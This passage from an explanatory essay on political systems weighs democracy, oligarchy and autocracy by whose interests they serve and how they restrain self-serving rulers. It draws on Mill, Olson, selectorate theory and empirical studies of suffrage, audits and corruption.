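Riker's worry about tactics still applies. If a town clerk quietly arranges the order of the votes so that a favourite valley wins, the clerk has more power than the other residents, even though everyone has an equal vote. Fairness therefore also requires that people have roughly equal means of organising, persuading and influencing which questions come up and when. The town could let residents propose the options and then draw the order of voting by lot. Chance is a poor substitute for voting, but using it to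 set the order would stop the clerk from controlling the result.

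## Whose interests does each system take into account?

Rulers take people's interests into account only if they know what those interests are and have some reason to care. A town can count every vote equally and still ruin the fishing below its dam because none of the voters thought about the effect downstream.

Mill argued that even well-meaning rulers neglect people who have no power over them. In 1861, when most British working men had no vote, he wrote that members of Parliament sincerely wanted to do their duty to the poor and made real sacrifices for them. Yet he doubted that they ever looked at a question from a working man's point of view. He suspected that every leading member of both Houses thought employers were entirely right about strikes. Mill thought the working men's case was sometimes just as good, though he did not claim it was usually better, and he said that Parliament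 ignored it.

Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men in 1867. In 1875 it legalised peaceful picketing and abolished a law under which workers could go to prison for breaking their contracts, while employers faced only a civil claim. The timing fits Mill's argument, though trade unions had also campaigned hard for the change.

Dewey argued that experts need ordinary people to tell them where the problems are, and he compared those people to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches. This argument is more about rulers' knowledge than their motives. Dewey added that experts who govern as a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, so rulers who started out wise would not stay wise.

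Mill's father, James Mill, left more people out. In an essay of 1820, which Ross Harrison (1998) summarises in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, he argued that all rulers pursue their own interests, so only a government in the people's hands will serve the people. But he thought the law could safely deny the vote to anyone whose interests other voters shared. He put women in this group because he believed their fathers or husbands would look after them. If he was right, giving women the vote should have changed very little.

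### How rulers find out what people need

A ballot carries little information. The 1,300 votes against the upper valley would not show whether people objected to the cost, the noise or the loss of the farms. Elections work mainly by giving politicians a reason to learn what voters object to before the vote, since an opponent who discovers a neglected grievance can win votes with it.

Newspapers and protests supply the details, including between elections. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) found that after bad harvests, Indian state governments handed out more food where more people read newspapers. But the news covers some people's troubles much better than others'. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) found that the United States was less likely to send relief after foreign disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when the news had less room for them.

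Autocrats also need to know what people want, if only to see unrest coming, and many invite petitions. China has offices at every level of government that take complaints by letter or in person, and many of its cities run telephone hotlines. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) tested the system by sending requests for help to 2,103 county governments through their websites. About a third replied. A reply was considerably more likely if the writer hinted at organising a protest or complaining to higher officials, but claiming to be a loyal party member made no difference.

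Petitions depend heavily on local officials, who are often the people the complaint is about. In China, superiors hold petitions against officials, and some officials have had petitioners seized on the way to Beijing. Officials also have reason to report good news, as when some made up harvest figures before the famine of 1959. An autocrat could check these reports by allowing independent newspapers and organisations, but this would also make it easier for opponents to find one another.

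Oligarchs hear mostly from people like themselves. The landowners who dominated the British Parliament in 1815 restricted grain imports, which kept rents high and bread expensive. Landowners still dominated Parliament when it repealed the restrictions in 1846, after a long campaign by manufacturers and the failure of the Irish potato crop. People outside a ruling circle can evidently influence it, but these campaigners were rich.

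### When excluded people gained power

The strongest evidence for Mill's argument comes from places where a group gained the vote and economists could measure what changed. Seven southern American states used literacy tests for voters until the Voting Rights Act banned them there in 1965, and registrars applied the tests much more strictly to black applicants. Just before the Act, fewer than 8 per cent of black adults in Mississippi could vote. By 1967 more than half of black adults in every southern state had registered.

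*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examines the money that state governments passed to local ones, most of it for schools, between 1957 and 1982. Counties with many black residents might have received more after 1965 even without the Voting Rights Act, as attitudes changed. The paper therefore compares the states that lost their literacy tests under the Act with Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had also had slavery and kept black people from voting but had no literacy test in 1965. Before the Act, the link between a county's black population and its state funding was changing in similar ways in both groups. Afterwards, funding per person in the average county in the states that lost their tests rose by 12.4 per cent more than in a county with the same proportion of black residents in the other four. For each additional ten percentage points of black residents, it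 rose by about 5 per cent more.

Black politicians cannot explain this shift, because few held office until about two decades later. White politicians seem to have sent money to people who could now vote them out. The figures do not show who benefited within each county, and a county could have spent the money on its white schools. But Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, reports that surveys after 1965 found more paved roads and street lights in black neighbourhoods and more black people in public jobs. Wright argues that white southerners gained as well, because black voters helped elect moderate governors who focused on schools and economic growth.

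*Black Empowerment and White Mobilization* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2023) found that white registration also rose in response, especially where black candidates had won seats on county commissions.

The effects of women's suffrage in America contradict James Mill's claim. States gave women the vote at different times before the Nineteenth Amendment did so nationally in 1920, so economists can compare changes in states that had extended the vote with changes in states that had not. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, found that legislators changed how they voted almost at once and that local spending on public health rose sharply, paying for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Only deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene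 prevents fell, so the decline is hard to attribute to general prosperity.

Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, used the same differences in timing and found that school spending rose by 13.9 per cent within five years. They also found that senators already in office became less likely to vote against progressive bills, so the change did not come only from electing new people.

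Southern black women still could not vote in practice, yet black children who grew up entirely after the change got about 0.9 more years of schooling, on top of an average of 5.2. This gives James Mill's idea some support, since voters did some good for children whose own parents had no vote. But voters did less for these children than for white children. When a southern district raised its school spending by 10 per cent, spending on white schools rose by 10 per cent and on black schools by only 5 or 6 per cent. The extra schooling raised the later earnings of other children, but not those of southern black children.

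Women in Indian villages could already vote but rarely held office. A constitutional amendment in the early 1990s required states to reserve a third of village council chief posts for women, and officials chose every third council on a list, which made the choice effectively random. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed public works in 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in a district of Rajasthan. They measured what men and women wanted by the requests each group had brought to the council.

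| | Share of women's requests for public works | Share of men's requests for public works | Result under reserved posts | Result under other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 sources built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
| West Bengal: roads | 31% | 25% | 41% in good condition | 23% |
| Rajasthan: drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 sources built or repaired per hamlet | 4.7 |
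| Rajasthan: roads | 13% | 23% | 90% in good condition | 98% |

The figures for roads are the most informative. In West Bengal, where women did most of the paid road-building work, roads were better under women chiefs. In Rajasthan, where men travelled to find work and women mostly did not, roads were worse under women chiefs. If women simply governed better or worse than men, the difference would have gone the same way in both states.

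Women chiefs were no more responsive than men to the particular complaints women brought in their own villages. They probably built more wells because they wanted wells themselves, which is close to Dewey's point about shoes. In West Bengal they had almost three years less schooling than the other chiefs, and a fifth could not read, so a competence test would have excluded many. One drawback of their choices was that their councils there were less likely to run an informal school, and men had asked for education more often than women had.

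*Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) found that deaths of young children fell in Brazilian municipalities that elected a female mayor. This evidence is weaker than a randomized study would provide, because voters chose the mayors.

### What a majority can overlook

A system can count everyone's vote without giving enough weight to everyone's interests. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on a measure that would make 60 of them better off by 1 point each and the other 40 worse off by 3 points each. It passes by 60 votes to 40. The winners gain 60 points and the losers lose 120, so the town is 60 points worse off. The people who win a vote are only some of the people, which is a problem for James Mill's argument that the people will look after their own interests.

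One remedy is to let voters show how much they care. In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted, each person gets a budget of tokens, and the number of tokens needed to vote on a question is the square of the number of votes cast. One vote takes 1 token and three votes take 9. If people in the example cast votes in proportion to their stakes, the 60 supporters would cast 60 votes in total and the 40 opponents would cast 120, so the measure would fail. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a version in 2019 to rank spending bills. Groups can exploit the method by coordinating their votes, and if people could buy votes with money instead of tokens, the rich could buy more.

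Majority rule does better when people do not know which side they will be on. In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule a person should want before knowing what questions would come up. According to the Rae-Taylor theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule gives each person the highest expected benefit if everyone is equally likely to prefer either of two options. The theorem also assumes that people have no special attachment to the status quo.

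Suppose five residents vote on proposed changes, each independently and equally likely to be for or against. Under majority rule, a resident on either side gets their way if at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 11 times in 16. The table compares this chance with the chance under other ways of deciding, for someone who does not know whether they will be among the rulers.

| Who decides | Chance that a resident gets their way |
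|---|---|
| One of the five | 60% |
| Three of the five, by majority | 65% |
| All five, by majority | 69% |
| All five, with four votes needed for a change | 62.5% |
| All five, with unanimity needed for a change | 53% |

Residents who know they are not among the rulers get the decision they want only half the time, the same as with a coin toss.

The result depends on everyone having about the same amount at stake. If the town of 100 passed ten measures like the one above, and people changed sides at random each time, the average resident would end up 6 points worse off, so everyone would have reason to require a bigger majority. If the same 60 people won every time, they would each gain 10 points and have no reason to change the rule, while the other 40 would each lose 30.

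The 40 are then a persistent minority, a group that loses nearly every vote that matters to it. Its members are not equally likely to be on either side of a vote, so the theorem gives them no reason to accept majority rule. They cannot trade favours either, because the majority does not need their votes.

From 1921 to 1972 the Ulster Unionist Party, which drew its support from Northern Ireland's Protestant majority, won every election to the region's parliament. Catholics made up about a third of the population, and historians often remark that the only bill the Nationalist opposition ever got passed was one to protect wild birds. Przeworski argues that losing parties accept defeat because they may win next time, but the Nationalists had no such prospect.

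### Protecting people who keep losing

Constitutional rights prevent a majority from imposing some losses on a minority. If a rule required the town to compensate losers in full, the measure that left 40 people worse off by 120 points in total would fail, because its supporters would gain only 60 points and owe 120. Rights help less with ordinary spending, where a minority may receive slightly less every year without any single wrong that a court would recognise. They must also be interpreted, usually by judges whom voters cannot remove, and they protect powerful minorities as well as weak ones. In 1857 the United States Supreme Court ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not ban slavery in federal territories, partly because a ban would take slaveholders' property.

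Federalism lets a group that lives mostly in one region decide some matters for itself, as French speakers do in Quebec. If the 40 opponents lived in a separate district and could reject the measure there, the other 60 would still gain their 60 points and nobody would lose. This works for schools or official languages but not for a reservoir, whose effects cross district boundaries. Federalism can also leave a minority under the control of a hostile local majority. Southern states ran their own elections, and it took federal officials to register more than 150,000 black voters by the end of 1967, according to Wright.

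Other remedies change how votes become seats. When a whole city elects every member of its council, a majority that votes together can fill all the seats. Under proportional representation, a party with 30 per cent of the votes can win about 30 per cent of the seats. Electing members from separate districts has a similar effect if the minority is concentrated in some of them.

Good Authority's *The hidden effects of the Voting Rights Act* (2026) describes research by Ferran Elias and Andreas Kyriacou on 130 American cities, many of which switched from citywide to district elections. In the cities that switched, black residents made up 26 per cent of the population and held 3 per cent of council seats in 1970. By 1990 they made up 32 per cent and held 26.2 per cent of seats. These cities spent more on water supply, and more black households gained complete plumbing, while white households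 saw no change. Good Authority notes that some opponents of *Louisiana v. Callais*, the 2026 ruling in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Act again, feared a return to citywide elections.

Districts drawn around a minority may give politicians elsewhere less reason to seek its votes. Some scholars blame such districts for the decline of the South's biracial coalitions, though Wright puts more weight on the loss of factory jobs after 1994. Proportional representation can let a small party decide which of two large ones governs, giving it far more influence than its share of the vote would suggest. It can also make governments take longer to form. Belgium, for example, took 541 days to form one after its 2010 election.

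A fair share of seats does not guarantee a share of power, because a party with 30 per cent of the seats can still lose every vote. Since 1998 Northern Ireland has therefore required unionists and nationalists to govern together and to agree on the most contentious decisions. This prevents either side from governing alone, but it also lets either side bring the government down. The region had no working government from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024.

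### People with no vote anywhere

Children cannot vote in any country, so they depend on adults voting with them in mind, and the American evidence suggests that it matters which adults vote. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) compared earlier and later births to the same mothers in 28 African countries, some of which had become more democratic in between, and found that democratization lowered infant mortality by 1.2 percentage points, about an eighth of the average rate. Some autocracies have also served children very well. For years Cuba reported a lower infant mortality rate than the United States, though the economist Roberto Gonzalez has argued that Cuban doctors recorded some deaths soon after birth as stillbirths.

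Future people cannot vote or protest, and present voters often neglect even their own future. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation, although they estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about 15 dollars in later damage. A ruler who expects to stay for decades, or to pass power to a child, might plan further ahead. Kuwait, where the ruling family has never faced removal by vote, set up a fund for future generations in 1976 and put a tenth of the state's revenue into it each year. But Norway, a democracy, has built a larger fund and limits how much of it governments spend. And the Soviet Union, whose planners did not face competitive elections, diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea dried up.

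Democracies have often treated foreigners badly. Britain widened its electorate while ruling hundreds of millions of people abroad who had no say in its government, and Mill, who worked for the East India Company, defended despotism over peoples he considered uncivilised. Autocracies have conquered and exploited foreigners too, but some have been more generous to them than many democracies. Uganda, which Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986, hosts well over a million refugees, lets them work and gives many of them land to farm.

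Some people cannot vote under any system, and for them democracy loses the advantage Mill claimed for it. Its remaining advantage is that other people can speak for them without the government's permission, as campaigners against slavery did in Britain and environmentalists do now, but this helps only if voters or politicians choose to listen.

### Who decides who may vote?

Voters can decide to admit new voters. In 1959 two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum rejected giving women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 two-thirds approved it. But someone had already decided who could vote in each referendum. If every electorate had to be chosen by an earlier vote, the first vote could never take place. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." Political theorists call this the boundary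 problem.

Whose interests a system takes into account can determine the result. In the British general election of 1918, a party that wanted independence won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats. In the six north-eastern counties taken together, most people wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. But two of those counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone, had Catholic majorities, and most Catholics there did not want to remain. A vote in any of these areas could have been democratic, but no vote could settle which area should decide.

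One proposed solution is to include everybody whose interests a decision affects. This fits Mill's argument, and it would give people who fish the river in the next town a vote on the reservoir. But whom a decision affects depends on which option the town chooses. If it chose the lower valley, the river might be unharmed and those fishers would have nothing at stake. Robert Goodin (2007) argued that we should therefore count everyone whom any possible choice might affect, which in principle would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything.

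A narrower principle includes only those who have to obey the decision. It matches existing states better and explains why foreign residents, who pay taxes and obey the law, have a strong claim to vote. It would exclude the fishers in the next town, because the dam harms them but the decision to build it doesn't require them to do anything. Arash Abizadeh has argued that even this principle gives outsiders a say in border policy, because border guards use force against them too.

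Neither principle justifies existing state borders, most of which came from wars, marriages and treaties. Oligarchies and autocracies got their borders in the same way, so this problem is no reason to prefer them. Neighbouring states can reduce the harm without merging their electorates. For example, the Dutch, who live at the end of the Rhine, can press their case on pollution through a joint commission of the countries along the river. But the commission works by agreement, so an upstream government can refuse.

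## Which systems stop rulers from serving themselves?

Rulers may know exactly what people need and still use their power for themselves. Mobutu Sese Seko built a palace in Gbadolite, his home village in Zaire, with a runway long enough for Concorde. On a smaller scale, the mayor in the reservoir town might choose whichever valley earns the most for the cousin's building firm.

Self-serving rule is usually called corruption, the abuse of public office for private gain, which normally implies breaking a law. But rulers can also serve themselves legally, as British landowners did in 1815 when they kept bread expensive.

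Plato proposed to stop rulers from serving themselves by forbidding the ruling class to own land, houses or money. Later writers mostly gave up looking for better rulers and asked what would make ordinary, fairly selfish ones behave well.

### Getting rid of bad rulers

Popper thought Plato was wrong to ask "Who should rule?" According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay in Der Spiegel (1987), Popper wrote that there are only two kinds of state, those where people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those where they can't. He argued that governments, not the people, rule in both.

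Elections can remove rulers who steal, and the prospect of losing one gives other rulers a reason not to. Voters don't have to know which tax policy is best, only whether the government has treated them badly, so Popper's argument is less vulnerable than most to Brennan's complaint about ignorant voters. But voters still have to find out about a theft, blame the right people and have someone better to vote for.

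Popper disliked proportional representation for this reason. It usually produces coalitions, so voters can't tell which party to blame, and a party that loses votes may stay in government by finding a new partner. Italy fits his argument. The Christian Democrats were in every government for nearly fifty years after the Second World War, until investigators in Milan uncovered bribery on a huge scale in the early 1990s. But Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden also use proportional representation, and they are among the least corrupt countries in the world. Two-party systems can blur responsibility too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that different parties often control the American presidency and Congress, which makes it hard for voters to tell who is to blame for a failure.

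Popper also wanted other institutions to balance the rulers' power. Courts, auditors and legislatures can act against theft sooner than voters, who may wait years for an election. These institutions also matter because voters may remove the politicians who believe in democracy, an objection that Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises to Popper's definition.

### Why a bandit might settle down

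Popper put all governments that people can't remove into one class, but some autocrats steal far less than others. The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), starting from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily and suppressed roving bandits. His subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them every year and the bandits soon moved on.

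Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so people in his path stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can steal from the same people again. He does better by taking only part of what they produce, so that they keep producing. He also gains by preventing murder and building roads, since richer subjects pay more tax. Olson thought most governments of large populations began with such bandits, who then gave themselves titles.

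The settled bandit's interests overlap with his subjects' only up to a point. Suppose the tax rate that brings in the most money is one-third. The ruler gets a third of any increase in national income, so it pays him to build a road only if it adds at least three dollars to national income for every dollar it costs. He will refuse to spend $1 million on a road that would add $2 million, because he would get back only about $667,000. He will also keep raising taxes until the last dollar he collects costs the country three dollars in lost production.

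To make the comparison fair, Olson assumed that a democratic majority is just as selfish as an autocrat. It taxes everybody and shares the proceeds among its own members, who also earn income. If they earn a third of the national income, the last dollar collected at the autocrat's tax rate costs them two dollars, one in lost tax and one in lost earnings, so they choose a lower rate. In general, a group that receives a share *s* of national income from all sources stops taking more when the last dollar it takes costs the country 1/*s* dollars.

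By this rule, an oligarchy of six families acting together would tax the town at least as lightly as a king would, since the families also own farms and shops there. But if each family arranges favours for itself and receives a twentieth of the town's income, it will pursue a favour even if the town loses nearly twenty dollars for every dollar the family gains. Olson made the same point about lobbies in democracies. He estimated that a typical American lobby represented less than 1 per cent of the country's earning power and so had almost no reason to care about the damage it did.

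The comparison with a majority also favors democracy too much. *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* (wyclif, 2023) points out that a majority need not tax everyone at the same rate. It can aim its demands at the minority, whose losses it hardly feels. The incentive Olson describes therefore protects people who are sometimes in the majority much better than it protects a persistent minority.

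### When the bandit expects to leave

A settled ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a herd of cattle is worth 100 and its owner pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects twenty more years in power will collect 200 by leaving the herd alone. One who expects only five more years will collect 50, and would get more by seizing the cattle and selling them for 100. Ignoring interest, seizure brings in more than taxation when the ruler expects to stay less than ten years. Olson noted that rulers who expect to lose power soon also repudiate their debts and print money.

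Even a patient autocrat has trouble reassuring his subjects. He can promise never to seize their property, but he can overrule any judge who tries to hold him to it. People therefore invest less than they would if they trusted him. Olson thought this explained why subjects used to wish their kings a long life and why they accepted the king's son as heir, though he was unlikely to be the ablest person available. A king who cares about his heir has reason to plan beyond his own lifetime. An autocracy without an agreed heir tends to have a crisis when the ruler dies, because any body strong enough to choose the next ruler would also be strong enough to remove the present one.

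Olson admitted that elected politicians have even shorter horizons than most autocrats, but he argued that a democracy's courts and laws outlast its politicians. People in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, and he could find no long line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property.

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2020) tests parts of this theory on armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, where they taxed output and offered protection, because coltan is a bulky ore that miners can't hide. Gold is easy to hide, and when its price rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. Villagers were better off with a settled armed group than without one.

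*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on time horizons. In 2009 the Congolese army drove a rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing, but was too weak to protect the villages afterwards. The rebels survived in the surrounding forest and began to plunder the villagers. For four or five years, the chance that a targeted village suffered a kidnapping in a given year was 24 percentage points higher, and the chance of a rape was 18 points higher. The rebels avoided places where soldiers were stationed and used informants to find out who had money, so they were apparently not taking revenge or trying to win the villages back. One villager explained that armed men who don't hold a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

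Olson's theory covers greed much better than ambition or ideology, so it does less well with the worst autocrats of the twentieth century. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Stalin and Mao did not behave like owners trying to maximise profit. Both were secure in power for decades, and both presided over famines that killed millions of the people they taxed. Olson had partly allowed for this, since he thought autocrats' appetite for armies, prestige and territory harmed their subjects more than their palaces did. But a ruler who wants such things may sacrifice any amount of national income for them, and then his long horizon doesn't protect his subjects.

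### How many backers a ruler needs

No ruler governs alone. Even Stalin needed police and party officials to carry out his orders, and keeping such people loyal costs money. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues built a theory of government on this fact, set out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the winning coalition is the group of people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler, and so might end up in the coalition. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly half of it or less, depending on the voting rules. A dictator's coalition might be a few hundred generals, officials and relatives.

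Suppose a ruler of two million citizens has 100 million to spend. The ruler could give the money to backers in cash or spend it on one public project, such as clean water, worth 500 to every citizen.

| Backers the ruler needs | Cash for each backer | Value of the project to each backer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 200,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 500 |

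The project would cost 100 million and bring the country benefits worth 1,000 million. But a ruler with 1,000 backers who built it would probably not last long. Each backer would gain 500 from the project, compared with 100,000 if the ruler divided the money among them. Above 200,000 backers, the project becomes the cheaper way to keep support. A ruler who needs a million backers may therefore build it without being any kinder than one who needs a thousand. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, the book concludes that good policies often harm a ruler's chances of staying in power and bad ones often improve them. The review also reports that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders.

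The size of the selectorate affects how much the ruler can steal. Suppose the ruler with 1,000 backers leads a ruling party of a million members, any of whom could become a backer. If a rival took over and picked 1,000 new backers at random, each present backer would have a one in a thousand chance of receiving 100,000, which is worth 100 on average. The ruler can therefore keep the backers loyal by paying each of them slightly more than 100, and can steal nearly all of the 100 million. In a small military junta where only 2,000 officers could ever be backers, each would have an even chance of being picked by the rival, so the ruler would have to pay them about 50,000 each and could steal only half the money. This simplified version leaves out whatever the rival might promise for help with the takeover, but it shows why one-party states with millions of members can be so profitable for the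 ruler.

The first statistical tests of the theory were flawed and made its support look stronger than it was. Countries with large coalitions are nearly always democracies, as Clarke and Stone (2008) noted in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*. The original analysis tried to separate the two by using only the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size could not predict, so any effect the two shared was counted as an effect of coalition size. When Clarke and Stone used the full democracy score, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or reversed. They also found that the original estimate, that people live 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, was more than four times too high.

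In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the statistical criticism but reported new tests in which coalition size still predicted what governments provide. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested an improved measure, which generally outperformed eight standard indicators of government type on 30 measures of policy. The theory's inventors ran both re-tests. Outsiders also rarely know whose support a dictator needs, a problem that better statistics can't solve. The model gives a convincing reason why narrow regimes reward their friends, but it has not shown that coalition size explains more than democracy does.

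### Threatening rulers with removal

An experiment can separate the threat of removal from the other things that come with democracy. In *A Simple Twist of Fate*, Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri put 240 people at the University of Valencia into groups of four, each with one ruler, for 20 rounds. In each round, the group played a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot, but the ruler chose how to divide the pot among all four. The groups differed in what could happen to the ruler every four rounds.

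| What happened every four rounds | Share of the pot the ruler kept |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the same ruler stayed throughout | 47.7% |
| The computer picked a ruler at random | 45.4% |
| The group elected a ruler | 39.9% |
| The group voted on whether to remove the ruler, and chance chose any successor | 34.9% |

Under every system, rulers took more than an equal share, which would have been 25 per cent. They took least when the group could vote them out. They took much less under that system than under permanent rule, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that ordinary elections also restrained rulers was only borderline. The difference between the two kinds of vote could also be due to chance, but the results give some support to Popper's emphasis on dismissing rulers over choosing them. Rulers who had kept more were more likely to lose a removal vote. In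 ordinary elections, where voters also saw how much each candidate had given to charity and how well they had done on a test, greed made no clear difference to who won.

Replacing rulers at random did little good, because rulers could not keep their jobs by behaving well. They also shared less in the last round before they were replaced, as Olson would expect. Similarly, filling offices by lot makes it hard for anyone to hold on to power, but it gives officeholders no reason to behave well unless somebody checks their work afterwards.

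Villages are a harder test than students dividing small sums, who know exactly what the ruler took and can't be bribed or frightened. *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports an experiment in 250 Afghan villages that received grants of up to $60,000 for local projects from the National Solidarity Programme. Half the villages, chosen at random, selected their projects by a secret ballot of all adults. In the other half, an elected village council called a public meeting, listened and then decided. The council drew up the list of possible projects in both cases.

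The study tested for elite capture, which is when a powerful few control decisions or resources meant for everyone. Before the programme began, researchers asked ordinary men, leading men and leading women which project they wanted most. In villages that held meetings, the project that came first was more likely to be one the leading men or women had wanted than it was in villages that voted. Observers saw how this happened at the meetings, where about half the council members spoke, but only one in eight of the village men who attended and one in twenty of the women did. In 35 per cent of the meetings, the council alone made the choice.

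The ballot did not affect which projects got onto the list, because the council controlled that everywhere. Villagers were more satisfied after a ballot, but in the published version of their study, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) found no systematic evidence that the projects did more good.

Olken's similar experiment in Indonesia hardly changed which kinds of general projects villages chose. The World Bank's *Can Direct Democracy Work in Rural Afghanistan?* suggests two reasons. Indonesian villages consist of scattered hamlets, so people argue more about where a project goes than what it is. The villages also receive money regularly, so people can take turns, whereas Afghan villagers had no assurance of a second grant and had more reason to fight over the first.

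### Mayors who can run again

Brazil provides the best evidence on theft by elected politicians. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The auditors found fake receipts, rigged contracts and payments for work that nobody had done. Because the lottery was random, having more political enemies did not make a mayor more likely to be audited.

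Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor can't run in the next election. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) studied nearly 500 audited municipalities and found that first-term mayors, who could seek re-election, stole 27 per cent less than second-term mayors. The difference remained when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win again. These two groups were presumably about as skilled, so greater skill at stealing probably doesn't explain the difference.

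The chance of re-election made the most difference where judges were least likely to punish a corrupt mayor, so elections seem to partly substitute for courts. But they only reduced theft, and first-term mayors still stole plenty. Voters can remove a mayor for theft only if they learn of it. Ferraz and Finan (2008) found that corrupt mayors did worse in the 2004 elections if the government published their audit before the vote rather than after it, especially in places with a local radio station.

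Audits also reduce corruption by making officials fear legal penalties. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found 8 per cent less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before, and attributed most of the reduction to this fear and less of it to voters. Olken found a similar pattern in more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Telling villages that government auditors would certainly check their road cut the share of money that went missing by eight percentage points, while inviting more villagers to meetings about the spending did little on average.

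The Brazilian results show that term limits have a drawback, because a leader who can't run again has less to lose. But without a limit, a popular leader may stay in office long enough to take control of the courts and the auditors.

### Half a democracy

Many studies have found that countries tend to become more corrupt when they move a little way from autocracy, and that corruption falls only once they are well on the way to full democracy. If the threat of removal reduces theft, corruption should instead fall steadily as countries become more democratic.

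Kelly McMann, Brigitte Seim, Jan Teorell and Staffan Lindberg (2020) studied which parts of democracy produce the hump. They used data on more than 170 countries since 1900 from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that asks experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of government. Introducing elections was associated with more corruption, and improving their quality with less. Small increases in freedom of speech and association were also associated with more corruption, and larger ones with less. Stronger courts were associated with less corruption, with no initial rise.

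Bad elections might make corruption worse. Candidates need money to campaign and bribe voters, and they can raise it by promising government contracts. If the government also cheats in the count, it can steal and still win the election.

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1993) suggested another reason, similar to Olson's point about bandits. A strong dictator can limit the bribes his officials demand, because if they demand too much, businesses close and there is nothing left to take. When he loses control, each official sets his own bribe. Suppose importers need a permit, and the number who apply is 100 minus the total bribe. A single official earns the most by charging 50, so 50 importers apply and he collects 2,500. If two officials must each approve the permit and each sets the bribe that earns him the most, each charges about 33. Importers then pay 67, only 33 of them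 apply, and the two officials together collect about 2,200, which is less than the single official did.

All of this evidence depends on measuring corruption, which people try to hide. The best-known measure, Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, combines the opinions of business people and country experts into a score from 0 (very corrupt) to 100 (very clean). In 2024, full democracies averaged 73, flawed democracies 47 and undemocratic countries 33. But these opinions may depend partly on how much corruption the press reports. When a country frees its press, people hear about more scandals, so part of the apparent rise in corruption after a small step towards democracy may come from more reporting. The same bias would make tightly censored countries look cleaner than they are, so the real gap between democracies and autocracies could be wider than the gap in their scores.

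People can misjudge corruption even in their own village. Olken had engineers dig samples out of the Indonesian roads to estimate what they had cost, and compared the estimates with what villages claimed to have spent. Villagers' suspicions of corruption rose only very slightly with the amount missing. Surveys that ask people whether they have paid a bribe avoid this problem, but they detect petty corruption, such as police taking bribes at roadblocks, and miss ministers who move public money into foreign accounts.

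None of these measures counts legal self-enrichment, such as an absolute monarch's family drawing on the treasury where the law allows it. The United Arab Emirates scored 68 in 2024, ahead of several European democracies, although its ruling families hold the top offices by birth and control much of the economy.

### Clean government with little competition

Singapore is the hardest case for the view that only real competition keeps rulers honest. It ranked third of 180 countries in the 2024 Corruption Perceptions Index, with a score of 84 out of 100. Bribery was common there under British rule, and in 1951 police officers were involved in the theft of a large shipment of opium. The British set up the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau in 1952, and the People's Action Party gave it much wider powers after winning power in 1959. Under a 1960 law, if a public official takes a gift from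 someone doing business with the government, the courts presume it was a bribe unless the official proves otherwise.

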